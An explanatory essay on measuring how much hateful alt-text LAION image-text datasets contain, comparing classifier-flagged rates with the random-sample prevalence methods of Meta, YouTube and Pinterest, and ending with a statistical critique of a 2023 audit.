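# Estimating how much hateful alt-text web-scale image datasets contain, using the prevalence sampling of online platforms

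## Image-text datasets, alt-text and the idea of prevalence

An image-text dataset is a large collection of pictures, each paired with a short text. Developers use these datasets to train models that search for images, label them or generate them from a written prompt. The biggest public ones come from the open web, and their texts are mostly alt-text, the words a web page attaches to an image. Some of this alt-text is hateful, and prevalence is a measure of how much. It is the share of a defined population that truly meets a definition of harmful content.

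Online platforms estimate how much hateful content users see by labeling a random sample of it and reporting a rate with its uncertainty. Researchers who audit image-text datasets have instead run a hate-speech classifier over millions of captions and reported the share it flags. That share can be well above or below the true share of hateful captions.

### From web page to dataset row

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, an influential image-text model, but kept private the 400 million image-text pairs it had used for training. LAION, a non-profit, set out to build a public equivalent of that dataset. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded LAION in 2021. Most open attempts to reproduce CLIP rely on public web datasets, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation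 Learning* (2026) names the LAION family as the most common choice.

The raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched the archive's metadata files for HTML image tags with alt-text. Web authors are supposed to write alt-text for readers who cannot see the picture. Screen readers read it aloud, and search engines use it to index the page. In practice it can be anything from a product name to search keywords or spam. Two real entries are "Green Apple Chair" and "pink, japan, aesthetic image".

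LAION's software detected the language of each text, then downloaded the image. It dropped texts of fewer than five characters, images under 5 KB and some duplicates. It then used CLIP to filter what remained, and this step removed by far the most material.

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training pulls the embeddings of a picture and its matching caption towards the same direction. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little to do with each other. LAION discarded English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 (its earlier dataset had used 0.3) and pairs in other languages below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left just under 6 billion. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this filter,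 calls the pairs before this step the raw dataset and the pairs after it the filtered dataset.

The rate of hateful text in LAION is therefore not the rate for alt-text on the web. The filter tests whether a caption fits its picture, not whether it is hateful, so a caption that insults the person in the photograph may pass.

LAION releases a set of metadata files with one row per image-text pair, but not the images themselves. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the announcement of the release, lists the columns: the image's address, the text, the width and height, the similarity score, and two estimated probabilities, one that the image carries a watermark and one that it is unsafe to view. To train a model, users download the images from their original addresses. LAION deliberately kept potentially offensive samples and tagged them so that users could decide for themselves. But the safety tag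 rates the image, and no column rates the alt-text for hatefulness, so anyone who wants that rating has to produce it.

### The versions and their use today

There are three main releases:

- LAION-400M, from August 2021, has 413 million English rows, which Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, traces to pages crawled between 2014 and 2021.
- LAION-5B, from March 2022, has 5.85 billion rows. Its English part, LAION-2B-en, has 2.32 billion. Another 2.26 billion are in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion have texts too short or too odd for the software to assign a language, often names of products and places.
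- Re-LAION-5B, from August 2024, is a cleaned subset of LAION-5B with no new rows.

The cleaning followed a December 2023 report by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who had found 1,008 links in LAION-5B to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset, then compared its rows with child-protection organisations' lists of known illegal images and addresses and removed 2,236 matching links (LAION, 2024). It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the images might expose children's private information.

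LAION then made two versions. For "research", it deleted rows whose image had an unsafe score above 0.95 and whose text also triggered a filter built from keywords that child-protection organisations had recommended. For "research-safe", it also removed most sexual images by lowering the cut-off to 0.45. LAION puts these removals at about 65 million and 176 million rows. The new total of 5,526,641,167 rows is some 323 million lower than the old one, which is more than the two removals combined, and LAION does not account for the rest of the difference.

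None of this filtering targeted hateful text, so a hateful caption on an innocuous picture stayed in the dataset. The filtering may still have changed the rate of hateful alt-text, because the captions of pornographic images are sometimes hateful.

The original LAION-5B is no longer the version to use. The hosting site Hugging Face has replaced one copy with a notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, that directs visitors to Re-LAION. LAION also offers a reissued LAION-400M to users who share their contact details.

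How much today's models depend on these datasets is only partly known. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image model from Stability AI, were trained on LAION data. Taylor and colleagues note that developers have since grown cautious about disclosing their sources. The 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for example, mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". The page where LAION hosts the English part of Re-LAION lists 33 models trained or fine-tuned on it, but several are older than Re-LAION, so the list evidently includes models trained on the original dataset.

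Openly documented research, which is easier to trace, still uses the datasets. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes an image generator, lists Re-LAION first among the sources of the generator's roughly 3 billion training images. *LAION-BVD* (2026) introduces a large video dataset and uses CLIP-type models trained on Re-LAION as a point of comparison in its experiments.

However, some teams replace the alt-text or mix it with other captions. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, had a model write new captions for 19 million Re-LAION images because they considered the original ones too noisy. The MOSS-Image team mixed the original alt-text with machine-written descriptions at a ratio of 20 to 80.

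### Why a rate, and why a sample

A model that learns from captions learns to connect pictures with the words people put next to them, including slurs, which is the main reason to care how common such words are. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) give another reason in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*. They describe a widespread belief that "scale beats noise", meaning that a big enough dataset makes up for its bad captions. Measuring the rate of hateful text tests part of that belief, since the text is diluted only if its share falls as the dataset grows. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en and found more flagged text in the larger dataset.

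A count of hateful rows alone would not show how hateful a dataset is, because the count also depends on the dataset's size. If, hypothetically, 0.2% of rows were hateful in both LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, the first would contain about 830,000 hateful rows and the second about 4.6 million.

LAION-2B-en is too large for people to read in full. Its texts average 67 characters, and even at an optimistic three seconds each, reading all 2.32 billion rows would take about 1.9 million hours, or nearly a thousand years of full-time work. LAION filters the data automatically because there is so much of it, and the hand checks it reports cover only small samples.

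Prevalence can be estimated from a random sample, in which chance alone decides which rows are read and every row has a known probability of selection. In the simplest kind, all rows have the same probability. Searching for slurs finds hateful captions quickly, but it cannot produce a rate because nobody knows how many harmless rows the search skipped.

Suppose that a labeler, meaning the person or language model whose decision becomes the item's label, reads 10,000 randomly chosen rows and finds 20 hateful ones. The estimated prevalence is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. Another sample of 10,000 might have held 14 hateful rows, or 27. A confidence interval expresses this play of chance. With p for the estimated share and n for the sample size, the textbook 95% interval is

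p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here runs from about 0.11% to 0.29%. If many people repeated the exercise with fresh samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. (For rare content the formula is a little rough, and a better one, the Wilson interval, gives 0.13% to 0.31%.) For LAION-2B-en, the textbook interval translates into somewhere between 2.6 and 6.7 million hateful rows.

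The formula does not include the size of the dataset. As long as the sample is a tiny part of the whole, 10,000 rows give as precise an estimate for a dataset of 2.32 billion rows as for one of 413 million. The formula also leaves out the labeler's mistakes, so the interval covers only sampling error.

A prevalence figure also needs a stated population. The share of rows counts each row once, while the share of training exposures counts a caption each time a model processes it, and the two can differ a lot. In a mixture like MOSS-Image's, the original caption is used only one time in five when a machine-written one is also available. If 0.2% of alt-texts were hateful and all the machine-written captions were harmless, about 0.04% of exposures would be hateful.

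### What a classifier flags

A classifier is a program that assigns each text a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be hateful. To turn these scores into a count, researchers choose a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. Birhane and colleagues used an open-source classifier called pysentimiento. One of their sample captions, a joke that begs anyone who knows a certain man to make him burn his trousers, scored 0.401 for hatefulness, so it would count as hateful with a threshold of 0.4 but not with 0.5.

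Lowering the threshold flags more hateful texts, but also more harmless ones. Beaumont faced the same trade-off for images. At a threshold of 0.5, LAION's safety classifier marked 2.9% of LAION-2B-en as unsafe, and Beaumont warned that the true share might be lower.

Three quantities describe the errors at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of truly hateful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that is truly hateful. An invented example shows how they interact. Take 100,000 captions, 200 of them hateful, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%:

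| | Truly hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | about 200 | about 340 |
| Not flagged | 60 | about 99,600 | about 99,660 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

By most standards this is a good classifier, since it wrongly flags only one harmless caption in 500. But there are 499 harmless captions for every hateful one, so false alarms outnumber correct flags, and precision is only 140/340, or 41%. The apparent prevalence, the share of captions the classifier flags, is 0.34%, while the true prevalence is 0.2%.

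If the same classifier is run on a cleaner dataset, with 50 hateful captions in 100,000 instead of 200, it flags 35 of them, plus the same 200 or so harmless ones. True prevalence falls by three quarters, but apparent prevalence falls by less than a third, from 0.34% to about 0.24%. Even if no captions were hateful, the classifier would still flag about 0.2% of them. Running it on more captions does not correct this error, because the confidence interval narrows around the share of captions flagged rather than the share that are hateful.

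Something similar happened with LAION's own image tags. Schuhmann reports that the LAION team checked 3,456 samples of LAION-400M by hand against the automatic tag for NSFW ("not safe for work") images, which was designed to err on the side of flagging. The tag flagged 77 images, 4 of them correctly, and missed 8 of the 12 NSFW images found by hand. Apparent prevalence was 2.2%, compared with 0.35% in the manual check, and the tag's precision was about 5%. Twelve true cases are too few to estimate the tag's sensitivity precisely, but the gap between 77 flagged images and 12 true cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

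The two figures are also easy to confuse. In the August 2021 announcement, Schuhmann gave the total NSFW rate as less than 1%, which agrees with what people found when they checked a sample by hand. The paper that followed in November, *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), gave less than 1% as the share of images *detected* as NSFW, but the tag had flagged more than twice that share in the hand-checked sample.

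## How platforms measure prevalence in practice

Meta, YouTube and Pinterest each estimate prevalence from random samples. All three use exposure weighting, which means an item counts in proportion to how often users see it.

Counts of user reports are easier to collect but hard to interpret. Between January 1 and May 27, 2026, users of the livestreaming platform Kick filed 179,914 reports of hate, doxxing or terrorism, and Kick acted on 1,774 of them. At Australia's Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, Kick's lawyer blamed a high volume of false alarms, while counsel for the commission asked whether the company was failing to enforce its rules, according to the Australian Jewish News' *Public hearings*. The numbers are consistent with either explanation. Kantor writes in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* that Facebook's users also report things that break no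 rule, such as posts about rival sports teams or spoilers for TV shows.

### Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calculates prevalence by dividing the estimated number of views of violating content by the estimated number of all views. It counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen or when the user clicks to enlarge a photo or video. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company counts views because a violating post may reach a million people or nobody, so the number of violating posts is a poor measure of their effect.

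Reviewers look at the whole post behind each sampled view, even if the user saw only part of it, and label it as violating or not. Because reviewers make mistakes, Meta says it may have two people label the same sample, with a third to break the tie if they disagree. It is unclear from this description how many samples get a second review.

For some kinds of violation, Meta uses stratified sampling: it splits views into subsets, samples each separately, and weights the results to estimate prevalence across all views. If violations were more common in Groups than in the main Feed, for example, Meta would sample views in Groups at a higher rate. This finds more violations for the same number of labels, which makes the estimate less uncertain.

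Meta gives most results as a 95% range, such as 0.18% to 0.20%, but gives only an upper limit for very rare violations. If reviewers found no terrorist propaganda in a hypothetical sample of 10,000 randomly chosen views, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.03%, because a rate of 0.03% would produce an empty sample about one time in twenty. Meta warns that such limits can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports even when prevalence has not changed.

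The measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views. It leaves out private messages, and Meta does not sample every remaining part of its sites for every type of violation.

The first hate-speech figure, for July to September 2020, was 0.10% to 0.11% of views on Facebook. According to Kantor, Facebook then defined hate speech as a direct attack on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. A year later, Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, put the rate at about 0.05%. Statista's *Prevalence of hate speech violations on Facebook worldwide* reports a rate of 0.02% for the third quarter of 2023, steady since early 2022.

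The latest figure, which Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, gave to the Australian commission in July 2026, is also roughly 0.02%. Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* (2026) reports it as a share of "content", though Meta's metric is a share of views. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes prevalence in the first half of 2026 as steady, with exceptions for nudity and violent content but not for hateful conduct, Meta's current name for its hate speech category.

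### Did the rule changes break the series?

In January 2025 Meta stopped searching automatically for most of the less severe violations, including most hateful conduct, and now relies mainly on users to report them. At the same time, it loosened its rules. Information Age reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke of dropping "a bunch of restrictions" on what people could post about immigration, gender and similar subjects.

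The change in enforcement doesn't make the series less reliable, because prevalence is meant to rise when more hateful posts stay up and people see them. The change in the rules is a problem, because posts that the new rules allow drop out of the numerator even if just as many people see them as before. A Meta spokesman's statement in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025" can therefore only refer to hateful conduct as Meta now defines it.

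Sources disagree about how much the definition changed. Good described the aim as "small changes to the policy", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes a rewrite that allows posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Meta could resolve this by labeling one sample of views under both the old and new rules. When it announced the first results after the change in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta called prevalence largely unchanged for most problem areas but gave no rate under the old rules.

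Earlier changes, by contrast, had widened the policy. Meta banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, just after the first quarter it measured, and also added blackface and stereotypes about Jewish control of the world. A wider definition should raise the rate, so those changes probably don't explain the fall from about 0.10% to 0.02%.

Measured prevalence also depends on how reviewers apply the rules. In late 2025, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how samples were labeled. A quarter earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had given the same explanation for most of the increase in several other categories. The published ranges are 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points wide, so a change in labeling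 can move a result well outside its 95% range. Meta did not list hateful conduct among the affected categories. But in March 2026 it said that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, which may also make later figures less comparable with earlier ones.

### YouTube's Violative View Rate

YouTube measures the share of video views that go to videos that break its rules. This rate covers every kind of violation except spam, so it is not directly comparable with Meta's figure for hate speech alone. YouTube has tracked the rate since 2017 and first published it in April 2021, when the latest value was 0.16% to 0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017 (YouTube, 2021).

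*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), written by a statistician at MIT, gives the fullest public description of how a platform measures prevalence. A classifier first scores each video. YouTube uses the scores to sort views into four strata, from lowest to highest risk, and puts views of videos without a score, such as very recent uploads, in a fifth. It then draws a random sample of views from each stratum. Trained reviewers watch the sampled videos and decide which ones count as violations, so the classifier scores affect only how heavily YouTube samples each stratum.

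Every day, YouTube recalculates how many views to draw from each stratum, using the violation rates it found there over the previous 90 days. If violations start appearing among low-scoring videos, YouTube draws more of the sample from them. Barnett suggested testing a shorter window, such as 30 days, because a 90-day average may lag when rates change fast.

Reviewers can consult senior colleagues and language experts. YouTube also waits 14 days after a quarter ends before it calculates the quarterly rate, which leaves time to correct mistakes. That rate is an average of the daily rates, weighted by each day's views.

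Barnett tested the design on an invented population with a true rate of 0.2% and a sample of 4,000 views, about what YouTube draws in a day. The last column here follows from his numbers:

| Stratum | Share of all views | True violation rate | Views sampled | Violating views expected in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
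| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100% | 0.2% | 4,000 | 24.4 |

The sample contains about 24 violating views, a rate of 0.6%, which is higher than the rate across all views because the sample deliberately overrepresents risky videos. To correct for this, YouTube multiplies each stratum's rate by its share of all views and adds the results: 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 1% + 0.01 × 5% + 0.04 × 0.25% = 0.2%.

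The standard deviation describes how far such an estimate typically is from the truth. A stratum with share W, violation rate p and sample size n contributes W² × p(1 − p)/n to the variance. Adding the five contributions and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample of 4,000 views would contain about 8 violating ones, and the standard deviation of its estimate would be √(0.002 × 0.998/4,000), or about 0.071 points. Matching the precision of the stratified sample would take about 6,900 randomly chosen views.

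That saving is useful but modest. More than half of the remaining variance comes from the lowest-risk stratum, where reviewers can expect to find only one violating view. Finding two would raise the estimate by 0.038 points, whereas an extra violating view in the high-risk stratum would raise it by only 0.004. Precision is therefore limited mostly by violating material that the classifier scores as safe. Finer strata hardly help. When Barnett split the four scored strata into eight, the standard deviation fell only to 0.052 points.

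Even with stratification, one day's estimate is rough, with a 95% interval that would run from about 0.09% to 0.31%. Over a 91-day quarter, the margin shrinks to about ±0.011 percentage points, which agrees well with the margins of 0.010 to 0.015 points that YouTube published for 2020 and early 2021.

Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". Google, YouTube's owner, commissioned and paid for the review. More importantly, Barnett had no access to the underlying data or the code, and did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. His judgment that labeling errors are probably uncommon rests on YouTube's account of its procedures. The review is therefore good evidence for the sampling design but weak evidence for the published rate, which also depends on the labels. (Its conclusion also gives the rate as about 0.01%, which must be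 a slip, since Barnett's own table has 0.18%.)

The last value in Barnett's table is 0.18%, for the first quarter of 2021. The rate had stayed between 0.17% and 0.20% for five quarters. Google still maintains the metric on its transparency site.

YouTube is more open than Meta about how rule changes affect the measured rate. Google warns in its *Transparency Report* that the rate will rise if the rules expand to cover a new type of content. Stricter rules on online gambling caused a slight increase in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Readers of that log can see when the definition changed, but not exactly how much of any change in the rate resulted from it.

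### Pinterest

Pinterest, where users collect and share images called Pins, has published the most detailed description of its system. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. Pinterest gives every Pin its own probability of selection, whereas YouTube sorts views into strata.

For each Pin that somebody saw on a given day, let C be its number of impressions (times it appeared to a user), and let Y be 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if not. Prevalence is then

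ΣCY / ΣC,

where Σ means adding up over all Pins. Pinterest knows C from its logs, but it can only learn Y by labeling. To choose which Pins to label, it gives each one a weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where s is a risk score from the company's safety models. The two exponents set how much impressions and risk matter. With both at 0, every Pin has the same chance. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, only impressions count, and with both at 1, the weight is in effect impressions times risk. The small constant ε keeps a Pin with a score near zero from becoming impossible to select. A Pin without a score gets the day's median, so new material stays in the sampling frame, the list from which Pinterest draws its sample.

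The probability p of picking a Pin on any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. A sample drawn this way contains far too many risky Pins, and the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, which dates from 1943, corrects for that. It divides each sampled Pin's contribution by the probability of drawing it:

estimated prevalence = Σ(CY/p) / Σ(C/p),

where the sums now run over the sampled Pins only. A Pin that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much.

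An invented example illustrates the correction. Suppose that 2% of impressions go to Pins with a risk score of 0.49, and 5% of those impressions are violating. The other 98% go to Pins with a score of 0.01, and 0.1% of those are violating. True prevalence is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.198%.

With both exponents at 1, and ε too small to matter, each group gets half the draws, because 0.02 × 0.49 equals 0.98 × 0.01. In 10,000 draws Pinterest would find about 250 violating Pins in the risky group and 5 in the other, which looks like a rate of 2.55%. But C/p is now proportional to 1/s, so each risky draw counts as 1/0.49, or 2.04, and each of the others counts as 100. The estimate is

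(250 × 2.04 + 5 × 100) / (5,000 × 2.04 + 5,000 × 100) = 0.198%,

as it should be.

Sampling by impressions alone would have found about 20 violating Pins instead of 255. But in this example both methods estimate prevalence with the same standard deviation, about 0.044 percentage points. This is because half the violating impressions are in the low-score group, and the weighted sample draws only half as many Pins from that group. If violations there were ten times rarer, weighting would cut the standard deviation by more than half. Weighting therefore improves precision more when the risk score misses fewer violations.

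In three policy areas that Pinterest does not name, weighting the sample by risk as well as impressions raised its share of violating items by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. Reviewers therefore find many more violating items for the same number of labels, but the prevalence estimate is not necessarily more precise. Dobi and colleagues show narrower intervals in a simulation where violating items had an average risk score of 0.8 and harmless ones 0.2, but they chose these settings for illustration and did not fit them to Pinterest's data. They also warn that very uneven weights can make a sample much less informative than its size suggests.

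Language models do most of the labeling. Each model receives a Pin's images and text along with a written policy, and returns a label, a reason and a confidence level. Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model must pass a test on a gold set, which contains items that policy experts have labeled with special care. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest repeats the gold-set test periodically. Pinterest reports that the models' accuracy is within about 3.2% of its human reviewers', at less than a tenth of the cost. It could correct its prevalence estimate for known labeling errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula, but in production it prefers to monitor the error rates and leave the estimate uncorrected.

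Pinterest does not use the risk scores to assign labels. If the safety models get worse, the intervals should widen, but the estimate should not become biased. When Pinterest updates the scores, it runs the old and new versions side by side to check that the two estimates agree.

With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change as small as 5% to 6.5% of a policy area's average prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.2%, that is 0.010 to 0.013 percentage points. The calculation compares one seven-day average with another and gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. The formula assumes that errors on different days are unrelated, which Dobi and colleagues treat as a best case, so they also check the results against past data. They add that in many policy areas, labeling decisions and shifts in topic affect daily movements more than sampling error does, and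 more labels would not fix that.

Pinterest keeps its prevalence rates confidential, so an outsider can learn how well the company can detect a 6% relative change, but not the baseline rate.

### Objections and replies

A low prevalence rate can still mean a large number of hateful views. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* compares Meta's practice to measuring Mount Everest in light-years and concluding that it is small. Andre Oboler, who heads the Australian institute, calculates that every 100,000 Australian Facebook users see hateful material 577,430 times a year, or nearly six times per person. At a prevalence of 0.02%, that would correspond to a plausible 80 or so views of any kind per user per day. His worldwide total of 5.8 billion hateful views a year is less reliable, because his Australian rate would imply about 17 billion across more than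 3 billion users.

Meta acknowledges in its description of the method that a small prevalence can still mean a large impact because the total number of views is so large. Readers need both the count, which shows how much harm there may be, and the rate, which lets them compare periods with different amounts of viewing.

*Prevalence barely changed while removals fell sharply.* The number of hateful items Meta acted on fell 79% on Facebook, from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. On Instagram it fell about 73%. The Online Hate Prevention Institute says steady prevalence alongside such a fall "should not be possible", unless Meta used to remove huge amounts of material that nobody would have seen or the metric leaves out much of what people do see. When the commission asked Good what might explain the fall, he said he did not know and did not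 want to speculate.

Removals may also have fallen partly because the new rules allow some posts that Meta used to remove. Those posts no longer count as violations in either figure. Fewer mistaken removals could explain another part of the drop, but probably a small one, because Meta estimated in late 2024 that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes.

The removal figure also counts items, while prevalence counts views. If Oboler's rate held worldwide, hateful content on Facebook would get about 4.3 billion views a quarter. If all 4.6 million items that Meta no longer removed were hateful and stayed up, with 100 views each, they would add 460 million views and raise prevalence from 0.02% to about 0.022%, which still rounds to 0.02%. With 1,000 views each, they would roughly double it. The rate could therefore have stayed steady even with more hateful posts, if those posts had small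 audiences. A steady rate is not evidence that nothing changed, especially since "roughly 0.02%" could mean anything from 0.015% to 0.025%.

*Prevalence does not show how exposure is distributed among users.* Suppose a million users each see 1,000 items, and 0.02% of all these views are of hateful items, which makes 200,000 hateful views. If these views were spread at random, about 18% of users would see at least one. With the same prevalence, 2,000 users (0.2%) could see 100 each while everyone else saw none, and those 2,000 would have a much worse experience.

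The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after Meta's changes. It found that violent threats had quadrupled, harassment had more than doubled, and racist and gendered abuse had jumped. According to The Star, Meta replied that it had not received the report before publication and that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased. Both may be right, because comments aimed at 100 politicians are a tiny part of what Facebook's users see, and abuse there could multiply without noticeably changing the overall rate. Meta also measures threats and harassment separately from hateful conduct, so its reply addresses only part of the finding.

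Meta also does not break its figure down by the group under attack, although its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions, has recommended that it label enforcement data this way. Good told the commission that he had no prevalence figure for antisemitism, which he called a "dynamic and shape-shifting problem", because Meta has no definition of it. The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can’t measure antisemitism* reports that no major platform could tell from its own data whether antisemitism was rising or falling.

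Platforms report averages more by choice than because of a limit in the method. Pinterest can already split a single sample by country, content age or the part of the site where the content appeared, although small segments have wider intervals. Dobi and colleagues also propose measuring user reach, the share of daily users who see at least one violating item. This would distinguish the two cases in the example above, but they leave it for future work.

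The hardest objection to answer is that Meta decides what counts as hateful conduct, instructs the reviewers who label the sample and publishes the result. Better sampling does not fix this. The Online Hate Prevention Institute argues that the true level must be higher than the published one because Meta fails to recognise much of the hate speech that people report. In a small example from the hearings, Meta at first found no violation in four antisemitic posts connected with the commission, then removed them on review. If reviewers make similar mistakes when they label prevalence samples, views of hateful posts are counted as harmless, and the 95% range does not account for the error. However, four posts cannot show how common such mistakes are, and reviewers may also label harmless posts as hateful.

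Part of Meta's defence is that measuring prevalence requires a written rule. In evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) said it could not give a prevalence figure for misinformation because no list could set out everything it prohibits, whereas its hateful conduct policy does specify what is banned. The company also pointed to the Oversight Board's published decisions and to a library of public posts that approved researchers can search. These allow outsiders to criticise the rule and to study posts under their own definitions, but outsiders would need the sampled views and the reviewers' labels to check the published rate. An audit of a public dataset is easier to check because anyone who has the metadata files can draw a new sample and label it under a different definition.

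## What audits of image-text datasets have found

Most of what is known about the rate of hateful alt-text in LAION comes from one audit, which Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and colleagues published in two versions in 2023. Both versions have the same sampling and main results. The first, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, also tests models trained on the data. The second, *Into the LAION's Den*, instead compares the text scores with LAION's safety tags for images.

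### The 2023 audit

LAION distributes its metadata in 32 files for LAION-400M and 128 for LAION-2B-en. Birhane and colleagues drew 100,000 random rows from each file, for a total of 3.2 million alt-texts from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. They ran them through pysentimiento, which scores each text from 0 to 1 on whether it is hateful, whether it is aimed at a specific target, and whether it is aggressive.

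From these scores they calculated what they call the Hate Content Rate (HCR). For a threshold t and N sampled alt-texts, it is

HCR(t) = 100 × (number of alt-texts with a score above t) / N.

Each of the three scores has its own HCR. An "any-of-the-three" version counts an alt-text if at least one of its scores is above the threshold. HCR is a form of apparent prevalence.

With a threshold of 0.5, the results were as follows (the last column follows from the others):

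| Dataset | Alt-texts scored | HCR | 95% interval | Alt-texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 3.2 million | 0.298% | 0.292% to 0.304% | about 9,500 |
| LAION-2B-en | 12.8 million | 0.344% | 0.341% to 0.347% | about 44,000 |

The HCR depends heavily on the threshold. At the lowest thresholds that Birhane and colleagues plotted, the HCR for hatefulness reached about 0.6% in LAION-400M and 0.7% in LAION-2B-en. LAION-2B-en, the larger dataset, had the higher rate for all three scores at every threshold, not only at 0.5.

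Both papers are unclear about which HCR their two main figures, 0.298% and 0.344%, describe. They first present the figures as the share of texts with a high score for hatefulness, targeting or aggression, and later as the share with a high score for hatefulness alone. The two rates could only agree this closely if almost every text with a high score for targeting or aggression also had one for hatefulness. Two of the five sample captions in the first paper don't fit that pattern. One of them, a T-shirt slogan, scored 0.559 for targeting but only 0.395 for hatefulness. One of the two descriptions is therefore probably a mistake, which readers can check using the scores that Birhane and colleagues released.

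### Where the 12% comes from

The audit's best-known result is that hateful content increased by about 12% with dataset size. Birhane and colleagues calculated this increase from the top of the interval for LAION-400M to the bottom of the interval for LAION-2B-en, which is (0.341 − 0.304)/0.304, or about 12% (they give 12.26%). The rates themselves differ by (0.344 − 0.298)/0.298, or about 15%.

They chose the nearer ends of the intervals to be cautious, and the result is cautious. A standard 95% interval for the relative increase would run from about 13% to 18%. In absolute terms, the larger dataset has 46 more flagged captions per 100,000.

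Sampling error cannot plausibly explain a gap of this size, so Pysentimiento does flag a larger share of LAION-2B-en. It is less certain that a larger share is hateful, because at rates this low false alarms could make up much of what it flags. It is also uncertain that size is the cause, because two datasets provide only one comparison, and these two differ in other ways, including a looser CLIP filter for the larger one. That comparison is not enough to support the phrase "scaling laws" in the first paper's title.

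### Differences between the files

Birhane and colleagues also calculated a separate HCR for each file. For hatefulness, the 32 rates in LAION-400M ranged from 0.26% to 0.33%, and the 128 rates in LAION-2B-en ranged from 0.297% to 0.382%. They compared the two groups with a t-test and reported a t-value of 14.48 and a Cohen's d of 2.64. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. They present the result as further evidence that the data gets worse with scale.

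However, the files in each dataset differ from one another only about as much as chance would make them. If 0.298% of a dataset's rows would be flagged, the rate in a random sample of 100,000 rows has a standard deviation of

√(0.00298 × 0.99702/100,000),

or 0.017 percentage points. For a rate of 0.344%, it is just under 0.019 points. The papers do not state the actual standard deviations, but the reported t and d imply about 0.016 and 0.018. The ranges fit as well, since 32 random samples from LAION-400M would typically spread from about 0.26% to 0.33%.

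The files behave like random subsets of their dataset, so the simple confidence intervals should be about right. If some files had come mostly from a few hateful websites, the rates would have varied more from file to file.

The Cohen's d of 2.64 also depends on the number of rows taken from each file. The same two datasets would have given a d of about 0.8 with 10,000 rows per file and about 8 with a million. When calculated for individual captions, d is about 0.008. The t-test confirms that the difference is not due to chance, as the confidence intervals had already shown, but a d of 2.64 does not show that the difference is large.

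### A failed extrapolation

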